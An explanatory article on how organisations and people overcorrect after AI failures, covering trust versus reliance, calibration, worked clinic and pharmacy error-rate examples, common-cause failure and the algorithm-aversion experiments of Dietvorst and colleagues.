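# Overcorrection after AI failures and its costs for safe adoption

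## What trust, reliance and oversight mean

Overcorrection after an AI failure means cutting the use of an AI system more deeply, more broadly or for longer than the evidence and the available alternative justify. For example, a hospital, a school or a single user might abandon a system after a serious failure and return to a method that fails more often. The opposite mistake is to keep using a system after its users should have stopped. Psychologists and engineers studied both mistakes in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators long before today's AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

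An imaginary clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, 100 of which show a tumour. Its radiologists find 85 of the tumours when working alone. An AI tool finds 92 and raises no more false alarms than they do, so the clinic buys it and has the radiologists sign off its readings. After a few quiet months, most of them sign without looking. Then the tool misses a tumour the size of a plum, which a student would have seen, and the clinic switches it off. The following year, the radiologists miss 15 tumours, compared with the eight the tool would have missed. Nobody complains about most of the 15, because they are faint shadows of the kind doctors miss.

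These figures do not prove the clinic wrong, because the plum-sized miss may have been the first sign of a fault introduced by a software update. If so, last year's 92 would not show how well the tool works this year. But anyone arguing the point has to distinguish what the radiologists thought of the tool, what they did with its readings, how often it was wrong, and who could notice its errors.

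### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goal. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Researchers have to ask people about trust because it is an attitude, but they can count how often people rely on a system. The two can differ. A radiologist who thinks poorly of a tool might still accept nearly all its readings because she has 200 scans to clear before six o'clock. A colleague who thinks the tool is excellent might seldom open it because it takes four minutes to load.

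The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of turning the machine on can also affect whether people use it.

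Later evidence suggests that trust and reliance are less closely linked than the word "guides" implies. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so someone who trusts automation more does not necessarily depend on it more. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking foolish, while they distrusted AI but consulted it constantly. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". The interviews show that trust and reliance can diverge, but eight interviews provide little evidence of how common this is.

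Surveys are much larger but measure something vaguer. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by the question-and-answer site for programmers, 6.6% of some 14,300 respondents trusted AI output for many tasks including important work decisions, and 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it. Yet 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Frequent use does not necessarily mean reliance, since a programmer who tests every suggestion before keeping it can use the tool all day and rely on it only for what passes. The same caution applies to the US Census Bureau figures from June 2025 in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). In those figures, 35.1% of adults reported that their household had used AI to find information, but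 only 13.8% of adults in households that used AI said they trusted the information they got.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The standard scheme for describing how people go wrong with automation was published in 1997 by Raja Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley of the engineering company Honeywell. It distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when operators stop monitoring the machine or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, and leave people with whatever the machine cannot handle. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. There was some abuse at the clinic, where managers reduced the radiologists'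 role to signing off and the radiologists then stopped looking.

The scheme is still in use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, starts from the same four words. But in writing about AI, "misuse" now often means deliberate harm such as fraud or hacking, so "overreliance" is a clearer term for what Parasuraman and Riley meant by it.

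They attribute disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose the clinic's tool wrongly flags 5% of its 9,900 healthy scans a year. That makes 495 false alarms beside 92 true ones, so about five in six flags are wrong. A radiologist who learns from this to ignore flags will also ignore the 92 correct ones. Designers contribute to this problem when they set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

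Lee and See described trust as the attitude behind these behaviours. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trusting the automation more than its capabilities warrant (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less than they warrant (distrust) leads to disuse. Their examples include pilots who failed to take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit.

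A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little help. Lee and See therefore also considered trust's resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes a better system from a worse one, and its specificity, which is how closely it attaches to particular functions and moments. Specificity matters most after a failure. If a tool misses a lung tumour, a radiologist whose trust is unspecific will stop believing it about wrist fractures too, while one whose trust is specific will want to know whether the fault affects wrists.

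They also wrote that trust can rest on a machine's record of performance, an understanding of how it works, or knowledge of what its designers meant it to do. Drawing on research on trust between people, they suggested that trust with only one basis is volatile. The clinic's radiologists knew their tool only by its record, so when it failed badly they had nothing else to weigh against the failure.

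### Four outcomes

Whenever a system gives advice, the advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person does not follow it** | Disuse | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong. Disuse is rejecting or avoiding a system when it would have done better than the alternative. Switching the tool off moves every scan into the bottom row, which eliminates overreliance but also discards every correct reading.

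How much harm that does depends on what the person would have done unaided, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the radiologists alone would find 80 of the 92 tumours the tool finds and five of the eight it misses, which makes up their total of 85. Without the tool, they would catch five tumours that it misses but miss twelve that it finds. The tool and the radiologists both find the other 80 and both miss the remaining three, so ignoring the tool makes no difference in those cases.

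Definitions of overreliance also differ on whether those three misses count. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, counts any acceptance of an incorrect output, so a radiologist who signs off the three misses is overreliant. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) counts only cases in which the person would have done better alone. That excludes the three misses, because she would not have done better on them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a similar idea in its measurements, counting overreliance only when the person's first answer was correct and wrong advice changed it. The plum-sized tumour is overreliance under every definition, but for faint shadows the choice of definition can change the count considerably.

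How often people follow a system's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. At that same rate of reliance, she is always right if she overrides the system only when it is wrong, but right just one time in three if she overrides it only when it is correct. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of whether people catch errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone, since a radiologist who rejects everything will catch every error the tool makes.

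Some experiments measure both kinds of error, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave 20 doctors 30 diagnostic problems each. For each problem, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence figure, chose again, learned the answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. So trust and reliance do move together within a series of cases, even though the correlation across people is weak.

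The 40% figure needs careful interpretation. The simulated AI was designed to be right a little over 72% of the time, and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time. When they disagreed, a doctor with no other information would have had little basis for choosing between the two answers, so even a sensible doctor could be expected to reject some correct advice. However, the doctors also had accurate confidence figures to help them decide.

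*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share misled rose above 10%. The 3.9% and 1.7% rates have different denominators, so they do not show which error did more harm. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from beginners. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices.

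### One error, an error rate and the alternative

A tool that misses 8% of tumours has about a one in 4,000 chance of detecting all of them in a set of 100. Even a tool that missed only 1% would more likely than not miss at least one. The clinic should have expected a miss, and could infer almost nothing about the rate from learning that one had happened. To estimate the rate, it would have needed the denominator, which is the number of scans that showed a tumour, including those where the cancer was discovered only when the patient fell ill. The miss was a salient error, one that is easy to notice and remember regardless of how informative it is about the overall rate. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring human judgement to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

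A system's rate means little until it is compared with the rate of whatever would replace it. Finding 92 in 100 falls short of perfection but is good if the alternative finds 85. At the clinic, the alternative is the same radiologists reading alone. Elsewhere it might be an older program, or a longer queue in which some patients get no reading for months. Another arrangement may be better than either keeping the tool as it is used now or removing it. Radiologists who read each scan themselves, and knew whether to believe their own reading or the tool's, would find 97.

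Some errors are also more serious than others. If the tool's eight misses were large, fast-growing tumours and the radiologists' 15 were small, slow-growing ones, the clinic might reasonably prefer the radiologists. Hunter and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask how to rank an AI that is more accurate but less robust than a person, and they leave the organisation to decide which quality it values more.

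Lee and See's definition of calibrated trust leaves out this comparison, because it matches trust only to the machine's capabilities. A radiologist who believes that the tool finds 92 tumours in 100 has perfectly calibrated trust in it. But if she wrongly believes that she finds 98, she will overrule it and lose patients. Calibrated reliance means following the system when and only when it is more likely to be right than the alternative, so she also has to judge her own accuracy correctly.

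Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter standard, common in recent research, on which reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying. That description is fair, but the standard is a poor guide for a radiologist who cannot yet tell the tool's good readings from its bad ones. She would find 92 tumours by complying and 85 by using her own judgement. The five more she could find by telling good readings from bad are a reason to teach her how.

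### Oversight

Oversight is the ability of people to notice an AI system's errors, correct them, and limit or stop the system. To notice errors, the clinic needs someone to look at scans before seeing the tool's answer, and it needs to learn of cancers diagnosed later. To correct a reading, a radiologist needs the time and authority to disagree with the tool. To stop the tool, the clinic needs someone with the authority to stop it and enough readers to carry on without it. The clinic could also have limited the tool by withdrawing it from lung scans or by asking for an independent reading of those scans alone.

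The clinic formally had most of this before the plum-sized miss, since a radiologist signed every reading and could have changed any of them, but overreliance had made that oversight ineffective. Passi and Vorvoreanu point out that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, while overreliance makes it hard for those users to oversee a system's weaknesses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Hunter and colleagues quote it, addresses this difficulty by requiring providers to design high-risk systems with an awareness of people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

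Heavy reliance does not rule out good oversight. The clinic could follow the tool on every scan and still monitor it closely. A blind rereading of 500 random scans would turn up about five tumours, far too few to tell a tool that finds 92% from one that finds 85%. The clinic would do better to trace every patient whose cancer appeared later and review the earlier scan. It would also have to specify who decides what. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* holds that people can work well with AI only if they can tell which decisions are theirs and which belong to someone else. A radiologist who has begun to doubt the tool on lung scans needs to know whether she may stop using it for them herself or must ask the head of department.

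## When giving up an AI system after a failure is a mistake

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI system to calculate doses for 1,000 prescriptions a week. The system gets about 2% of them wrong, compared with 5% when the pharmacists work without it. One day it calculates ten times the right dose for a child. A nurse notices in time, and the pharmacy switches the system off the same day.

Whether the pharmacy has overcorrected depends on the size, breadth and duration of its cut in AI use. Size is how much use falls in the cases affected. Pharmacists might recheck every child's dose, for example, or stop using the system for children altogether. Breadth is the range of cases, sites and products affected, which could run from one drug to every AI system in the hospital. A cut is an overcorrection to the extent that it removes the system from cases where, on the evidence available at the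 time, the system would probably do less harm than its replacement. The exception is a cut that also brings enough information or protection to justify the extra harm.

Cutting back use of an AI system after a failure can be right in some respects and excessive in others. It might be right to stop using the dosing system for children that evening, but excessive to stop using it for adults as well, or to keep it off for a year after the vendor has repaired the fault. The cutback can also be too small, as when the system now gets every child's dose wrong and the only response is a memo asking staff to take more care.

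### Withdrawal, pause and refusal

Withdrawing an AI system is justified when the alternative would probably do better, whatever the motive. If the pharmacists had been more accurate than the system all along, the pharmacy was right to stop using it, even if it acted only out of fear, and should have done so sooner.

Pausing an AI system to investigate a failure can be right even when the system is probably sound. It counts as a pause rather than a withdrawal only if someone is investigating a specific question and use will resume at a set point if the answer is good.

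Some people refuse AI on principle. They may believe that a machine should never sentence a prisoner or comfort a dying patient, however well it does so. Error rates cannot refute this view because it is not based on them. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four studies, found that between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed the AI applications it asked about, and that most opponents gave answers suggesting that the consequences would not change their minds. When the researchers later gave participants a task in which AI was useful, those one standard deviation higher on the scale of moral opposition used it 42% less.

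People who refuse to use AI on moral principle are not overcorrecting, since the failure did not cause their refusal. Their principle can still be criticized. The study's first author accepts that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is, according to her colleague Michael Inzlicht. The studies also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms, which can make it hard to tell a principle from a reaction to a failure. It helps to ask whether they would use the system if it never made a mistake.

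### Was the system better to begin with?

A critic who accuses the pharmacy of overcorrecting has to establish three claims, each of which could be false: that the system did better than the pharmacists, that the overdose did not change this, and that switching the system off causes more harm than it prevents.

The pharmacy knows both error rates, but many organisations know neither. A vendor's test scores are a poor substitute. Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Reform Government Is Much Harder Than It Looks* objects to plans to replace officials with AI based on results such as bar exam scores, since answering bar exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. An organisation's own experience may not reveal these rates either. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* studies a person supervising a machine that makes repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform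 a biopsy. The supervisor's working conditions can prevent her from learning whether she or the machine decides better, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains. For instance, a doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy has no tissue sample to show whether she was right.

Even an accurate average does not show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a city where 100 people a year had died, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but 40 of the dead would be pedestrians. They argue that an acceptably safe system must satisfy several constraints, including limits on who bears the risk, not just achieve a low total. US regulators already work somewhat like this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration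 looks for a defect or behaviour that it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically compared a vehicle's overall risk with a human driver's.

This is a serious objection to any charge of overcorrection based on averages alone. But Koopman and Widen accept that a constraint may reduce net safety, so anyone who invokes one should be able to explain why it is worth the additional harm. A breach may also call for restricting only the uses where the failure shows a hazard. For example, a regulator could bar driverless cars from freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

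### What one more error shows

If the pharmacy's comparison is sound, it still has to decide how much one overdose should change its estimate of the system's error rate. A common way is to express the estimate as a Beta distribution, whose two numbers act as counts of past errors and successes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this method as its benchmark for how a rational user's trust in an AI should change. Beta(2, 98) represents two errors and 98 successes, so the expected error rate is 2/100, or 2%. One more error makes it Beta(3, 98), with an expected rate of 3/101, or about 3%.

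The pharmacists' error rate is 5%, so on this calculation switching the system off is a mistake. The estimate would rise above 5% only after four errors in a row. The correct doses given since the overdose would lower it.

An AI system that fails at a task humans find easy does not necessarily perform badly overall. If a system gives a child ten times the right dose, people may conclude that it cannot be trusted with anything, because they would not expect that mistake from a pharmacist. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested this kind of inference in laboratory experiments. People assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so read too much into its failures on easy tasks.

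However, the calculation assumes that errors occur independently and at a steady rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overdose came from a defect in last week's software update, and that this defect causes the system to get every child's dose wrong. Children account for a tenth of prescriptions. If the defect exists, the system fails on that 10% and on 2% of the rest, for a total of 11.8%. If it does not, the error rate is the 3% already calculated. The average of the two is 7.4%, which is higher than the pharmacists' rate.

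| What the pharmacy does next week | Expected wrong doses per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Uses the system for everyone | 74 |
| Stops using it for everyone | 50 |
| Stops using it for children only | 27 |

Stopping use of the system altogether is now better than carrying on, but stopping only for children's prescriptions is much better than either. The pharmacy has that option only because it can tell which prescriptions are for children. If the suspected defect affected a tenth of cases and the pharmacy couldn't tell which ones, it would have to choose between 74 errors if it carried on and 50 if it stopped. A complete stop would then be right until someone found out more.

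The 50% is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Stopping completely is better than carrying on as before if the chance of the defect is above about 23%. A chance of just over 2% is enough to justify stopping for the children's prescriptions alone, because the defect would be so much worse than the pharmacists' ordinary errors. A small suspicion can therefore justify a narrow restriction even when it does not justify a complete stop.

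The system's record also limits what the defect could be. If the defect had always existed, the chance of seeing two or fewer errors in 100 ordinary prescriptions would have been less than 1 in 2,000. So the defect must be new or affect cases the record did not include. The pharmacy should ask what has changed since it last measured the error rate: the software, the patients, the drugs, or the way staff enter a child's weight.

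### Common-cause failure

Suppose the hospital has 20 pharmacists who share the work equally, and one of them makes the same tenfold error. There may again be a 50% chance that she has a lasting misunderstanding and gets every child's dose wrong. But she handles only a twentieth of the prescriptions, so this risk raises the hospital's expected error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with nearly five points for the AI system, which handles them all. Any other hospitals running the same software would have the same problem.

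A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail because of one shared cause. Nuclear plants keep spare diesel generators in case one does not start, but a spare is of little use if the same maintenance mistake has disabled it too. When one component fails because of a deficiency in how the plant is run, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore raises its estimate of the chance that the others will fail. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how. Let Q be the probability that a generator fails, and let α be the share of failures that involve both generators in a pair. Once one has failed, the estimated probability that the other fails too is (1 − α)Q + α. If Q is 1% and α is 5%, the estimate rises to about 6%.

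Plant operators often respond by testing the other generator and reporting that it works, but the NRC does not accept this as a reason to lower the estimate. In one of its examples, a generator failed to start because fresh paint had jammed its fuel controls. The other generator had not been painted recently, but the NRC was concerned that staff had not checked that the equipment still worked after maintenance, a lapse that could have disabled the other generator in some other way. Similarly, a vendor that corrects one drug's dose for children has not shown that the cause is gone if the update went out without proper testing. The NRC acknowledges that its method can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

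Software is especially prone to such failures. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) warns that identical copies can fail together because of a design defect that testing did not reveal, and that most digital control systems are too complex to test fully. AI does not always fail so uniformly, since a chatbot that samples its words at random may get a question wrong once and right the next time. People can also share a cause of error, such as a misprinted dosing table, but one model can make far more decisions than one person, all dependent on the same training and code. One advantage is that a single repair can correct every copy, whereas a hospital might have to retrain its pharmacists one by one.

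How widely to cut back on AI after a failure also depends on which systems and tasks could share its cause. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalise more broadly from an AI system's failure than from a human's. Some of this is sensible, because a failure in one copy of a program is strong evidence about the other copies, though it is weaker evidence about a different company's product and weaker still about an unrelated task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that users carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another, whereas a rational user in its benchmark would start afresh. But starting afresh is rational only if the tasks have no common source of error. A fault in how the pharmacy's system reads a patient's weight could affect both doses and dietary advice.

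Rival products may also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate the case for distrusting all three when one fails, because they are based on the difference between each forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader problem, which is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure is less open to that objection, because difficulty alone does not explain why the models chose the same wrong answer.

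Switching to a rival product will not help a pharmacy if that product fails on the same prescriptions, whether the cause is shared training data or badly written prescriptions. If the prescriptions are simply hard, the pharmacists may get them wrong too.

### Severity and the value of waiting

The comparison so far treats every wrong dose as equally harmful. If the system gets 3% of doses wrong and the pharmacists 5%, the pharmacists become the better choice once the system's average error does about 1.7 times as much harm as theirs. A few tenfold overdoses among many trivial errors could easily produce that ratio. Koopman and Widen add that some systems face many hazards, each so rare that it may never come up in testing, so a good record may not include the worst failures.

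But people also overestimate what they gain by stopping. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) attributes this partly to probability neglect, which is focusing on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. In an experiment the paper describes, people said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, the medians were $1 and $18. Someone who thinks about a tenfold overdose the way these people thought about the shock will demand much the same response whether such overdoses happen once a week or once a decade.

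Zeckhauser and Sunstein's main historical example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer, yet for about 30 years afterwards nobody in the United States started building a new nuclear plant, although utilities finished many that were already under construction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein are sure that pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead did more damage to health, but they do not calculate how much. Rising construction costs had also put utilities off nuclear power before the accident.

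The best argument for stopping anyway is that it gives the pharmacy time to find out what went wrong. If the pharmacy pauses the system for everyone for a week, it can expect 50 wrong doses, compared with 27 if it pauses it only for children. Those 23 or so extra wrong doses may be reasonable if nobody yet knows which patients are at risk. Once the pharmacy knows whether the defect exists, it can either keep children's prescriptions with the pharmacists or return to full use, and expect between 23 and 30 wrong doses a week. Continuing the full pause after that would add 20 to 27 wrong doses a week without the pharmacy learning anything more.

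Economists disagree about the value of waiting to adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that gradual adoption is best if society learns about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that this conclusion changes if people learn about the risks only by using the technology.

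In Gans's model, a technology brings a benefit b in each of two periods, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, the regulator stops it; if not, society gains b again in the second period, discounted by δ. The expected value of trying it is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula gives a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9, the technology is worth trying up to a 39% chance of harm. If first-period use did not reveal whether it was harmful, the limit would be 25%.

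The pharmacy can avoid that risk by running last month's children's prescriptions through the system and checking the answers without giving anyone a dose. Gans's argument applies more strongly when a fault appears only in live use, for example because it depends on how staff and software respond to each other. In such cases, stopping use completely may also end any chance of learning whether the system is safe.

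Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a related problem the hot stove effect. People who drop an option after a bad start never learn that they were unlucky, whereas people who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake. This creates a lasting bias against options that at first seemed worse than they were. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to people who use an option less but do not abandon it. Denrell and March also found that protection against rejecting good options too early makes people more likely to stay with bad ones, so the pharmacy should not persist regardless.

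Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a pause only if the system is more likely to cause it than the alternative. A pharmacist's error can also kill a child. Adoption itself may be hard to reverse. If the hospital has dismissed its pharmacists, it cannot easily return to them after a failure, and Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, it can be best to adopt only in part. Abandoning a system can be equally hard to undo if the hospital ends the contract and loses the staff who knew how to run it.

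### Judging with hindsight

Suppose the pharmacy stops using the system for children, investigates for a week and finds that the overdose was an isolated error, not the result of a defect. The pause was still the right decision, not an overcorrection, because the pharmacy faced a 50% chance of a defect that would have affected 100 children a week. If it repeatedly investigates on the same evidence, half of its investigations will find nothing, and it will still have been right to carry them out. Zeckhauser and Sunstein make the general point that rational choice depends on expected values, which nobody can observe from a single outcome.

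The same reasoning can justify some decisions to keep using a system. If the pharmacy had good grounds for putting the chance of a defect at one in 1,000 and kept the system running, a second overdose would not by itself prove that the decision was wrong. The decision would have been wrong if the pharmacy had ignored a warning from the vendor, or if an hour's checking would have exposed the fault, because people should know what they could easily have found out. Each new finding calls for a new decision, so a pause that was right at first can be an overcorrection a month later.

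### A test for overcorrection

These questions apply to any decision to stop, restrict or continue using an AI system after a failure:

1. Would the people involved use the system if it never failed? If not, they are refusing on principle, and error rates cannot settle the matter.
2. On the evidence available at the time, how much harm would the system have done on the affected cases, and how much would its actual replacement have done? The answer should include the severity of the errors and who suffers them.
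3. Could the failure have a cause that affects other cases, copies or products, and which ones?
4. Does the cut cover the cases where the system would now probably do worse, and spare those where it would do better?
5. If the cut goes further than that, is someone using the time to learn something that could change the decision, and does the cut end when they have learned it?

Cutting back an AI system is an overcorrection if the cut goes further than the answers to questions 2 and 3 support and also fails question 5. Continuing to use the system is the opposite error if those answers favour the replacement. Question 2 is easy to answer in experiments such as those of the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst, in which people see an algorithm err and then choose whether to use it, because the researchers know how accurate the algorithm and the alternative are. A school or company that bans a chatbot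 often hasn't measured the accuracy of either the chatbot or its replacement.

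## Do people drop algorithms after seeing them err?

People often abandon algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithm has just outperformed them. The best-known evidence is a set of five experiments in which people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. It is less clear how much of this reaction is specific to algorithms. In other experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and also abandoned human advisers who made glaring mistakes.

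### Betting on a model

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an admissions officer at a business school. For each of a series of real former students, participants read eight facts, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the student's success as a percentile of the class. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model, built on data from hundreds of past students, that used the same facts to predict students' success.

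The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each how far off they were. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors. A third group saw both their own errors and the model's, and a control group had no practice round. Before forecasting for ten more students, all participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that came within five percentiles of the truth.

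The other studies varied this design. Study 2 showed all 206 participants both sets of errors and compared payment rules. Studies 3a (410 people) and 3b (1,036) moved online and used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single forecast. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

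The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Participants in Study 1 would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts and $1.38 by choosing their own.

The online chapter *Reproducing the original findings* recalculates the choices in Study 3b, the largest of the five, from the original data:

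| What participants had seen | Participants | Share who bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. If watching the model made no difference, a gap that large would arise about three times in a million. Seeing their own errors had no detectable effect on people's choices.

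The drop was much larger in some of the other studies. Based on the test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report, the share of people choosing the model in Study 1 was about 40 percentage points lower among those who had seen both sets of forecasts than among those who had not seen the model's. The gap was about 24 points in Study 4 and between 13 and 16 in the two airline studies, where the model's lead was greatest. This suggests that people took some account of how good the model was, but the airline studies also differed in their participants and payments, so the model's lead may not be the reason.

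The payment rule also affected participants' choices in Study 2. Those who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were less likely to choose the model than those who had to come closer or whose pay depended on their average error. The looser target raised their confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

### People who saw the model win

Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better over the practice rounds, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

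That percentage combines results from different tasks. In Study 1, the model's lead over the 15 practice students was small enough that about a third of the people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's did at least as well as the model. Betting on themselves was not clearly unreasonable, although they knew that the model drew on far more students than they had seen. A fairer test leaves these people out. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, people who saw the model win were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it forecast.

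In Study 3a, the same comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.111), most likely because the study was too small. Its figures imply a gap of about 10 points, close to the gap of about 12 in Study 3b, which had two and a half times as many people in the comparison.

A more serious doubt comes from a footnote, where Dietvorst and colleagues explain that they ran Study 3b because some similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results and they wanted to be sure that Study 3a was not a fluke. Study 3b settles that question for the airline task, but the weaker results suggest that the average effect across everything they tried was smaller than the five main studies indicate.

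Few researchers seem to have repeated the experiment exactly. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning replications, lists only one published replication, Jung and Seiter's 2021 replication of Study 3b. They found an effect similar to the original, which was about 14 points. Their result makes the Study 3b finding more credible but provides little evidence about the much larger effect in Study 1.

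### Better beliefs, worse bets

Participants' answers to other questions in Study 3b suggest that watching the model err did not lead them to conclude, wrongly, that it was worse than they were.

People in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only six. People who had watched it forecast lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high but much closer to the truth. Watching the model therefore gave people a more accurate view of its abilities but led them to make worse bets.

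Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts were also realistic about how they compared with the model. On average, they expected the model to miss by 6.5 ranks and themselves to miss by 8.3, yet 58% of them bet on themselves.

The confidence ratings help explain this. Before seeing any of the model's forecasts, participants had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster. Afterwards they had about equal confidence in both, and most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. Participants seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model than in the human before they would put money on it, and a few ordinary errors were enough to remove that difference.

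In later work, Dietvorst and Bharti theorise that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the last (summarised in Antoniou, 2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*). Suppose a model always misses by four ranks, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by ten the other half. The person's average error is five, so the model is better. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the model causes 2 units of displeasure each time and the person causes about 1.6 on average. Someone who feels this way will choose the person for the chance of a perfect answer.

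This cannot fully explain the 2015 results, because participants in every group asked thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. In Study 3b, even among those who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 55% bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it. Participants also thought that people learn from their mistakes better than models do, which might make a human's past errors seem less relevant to the next forecast.

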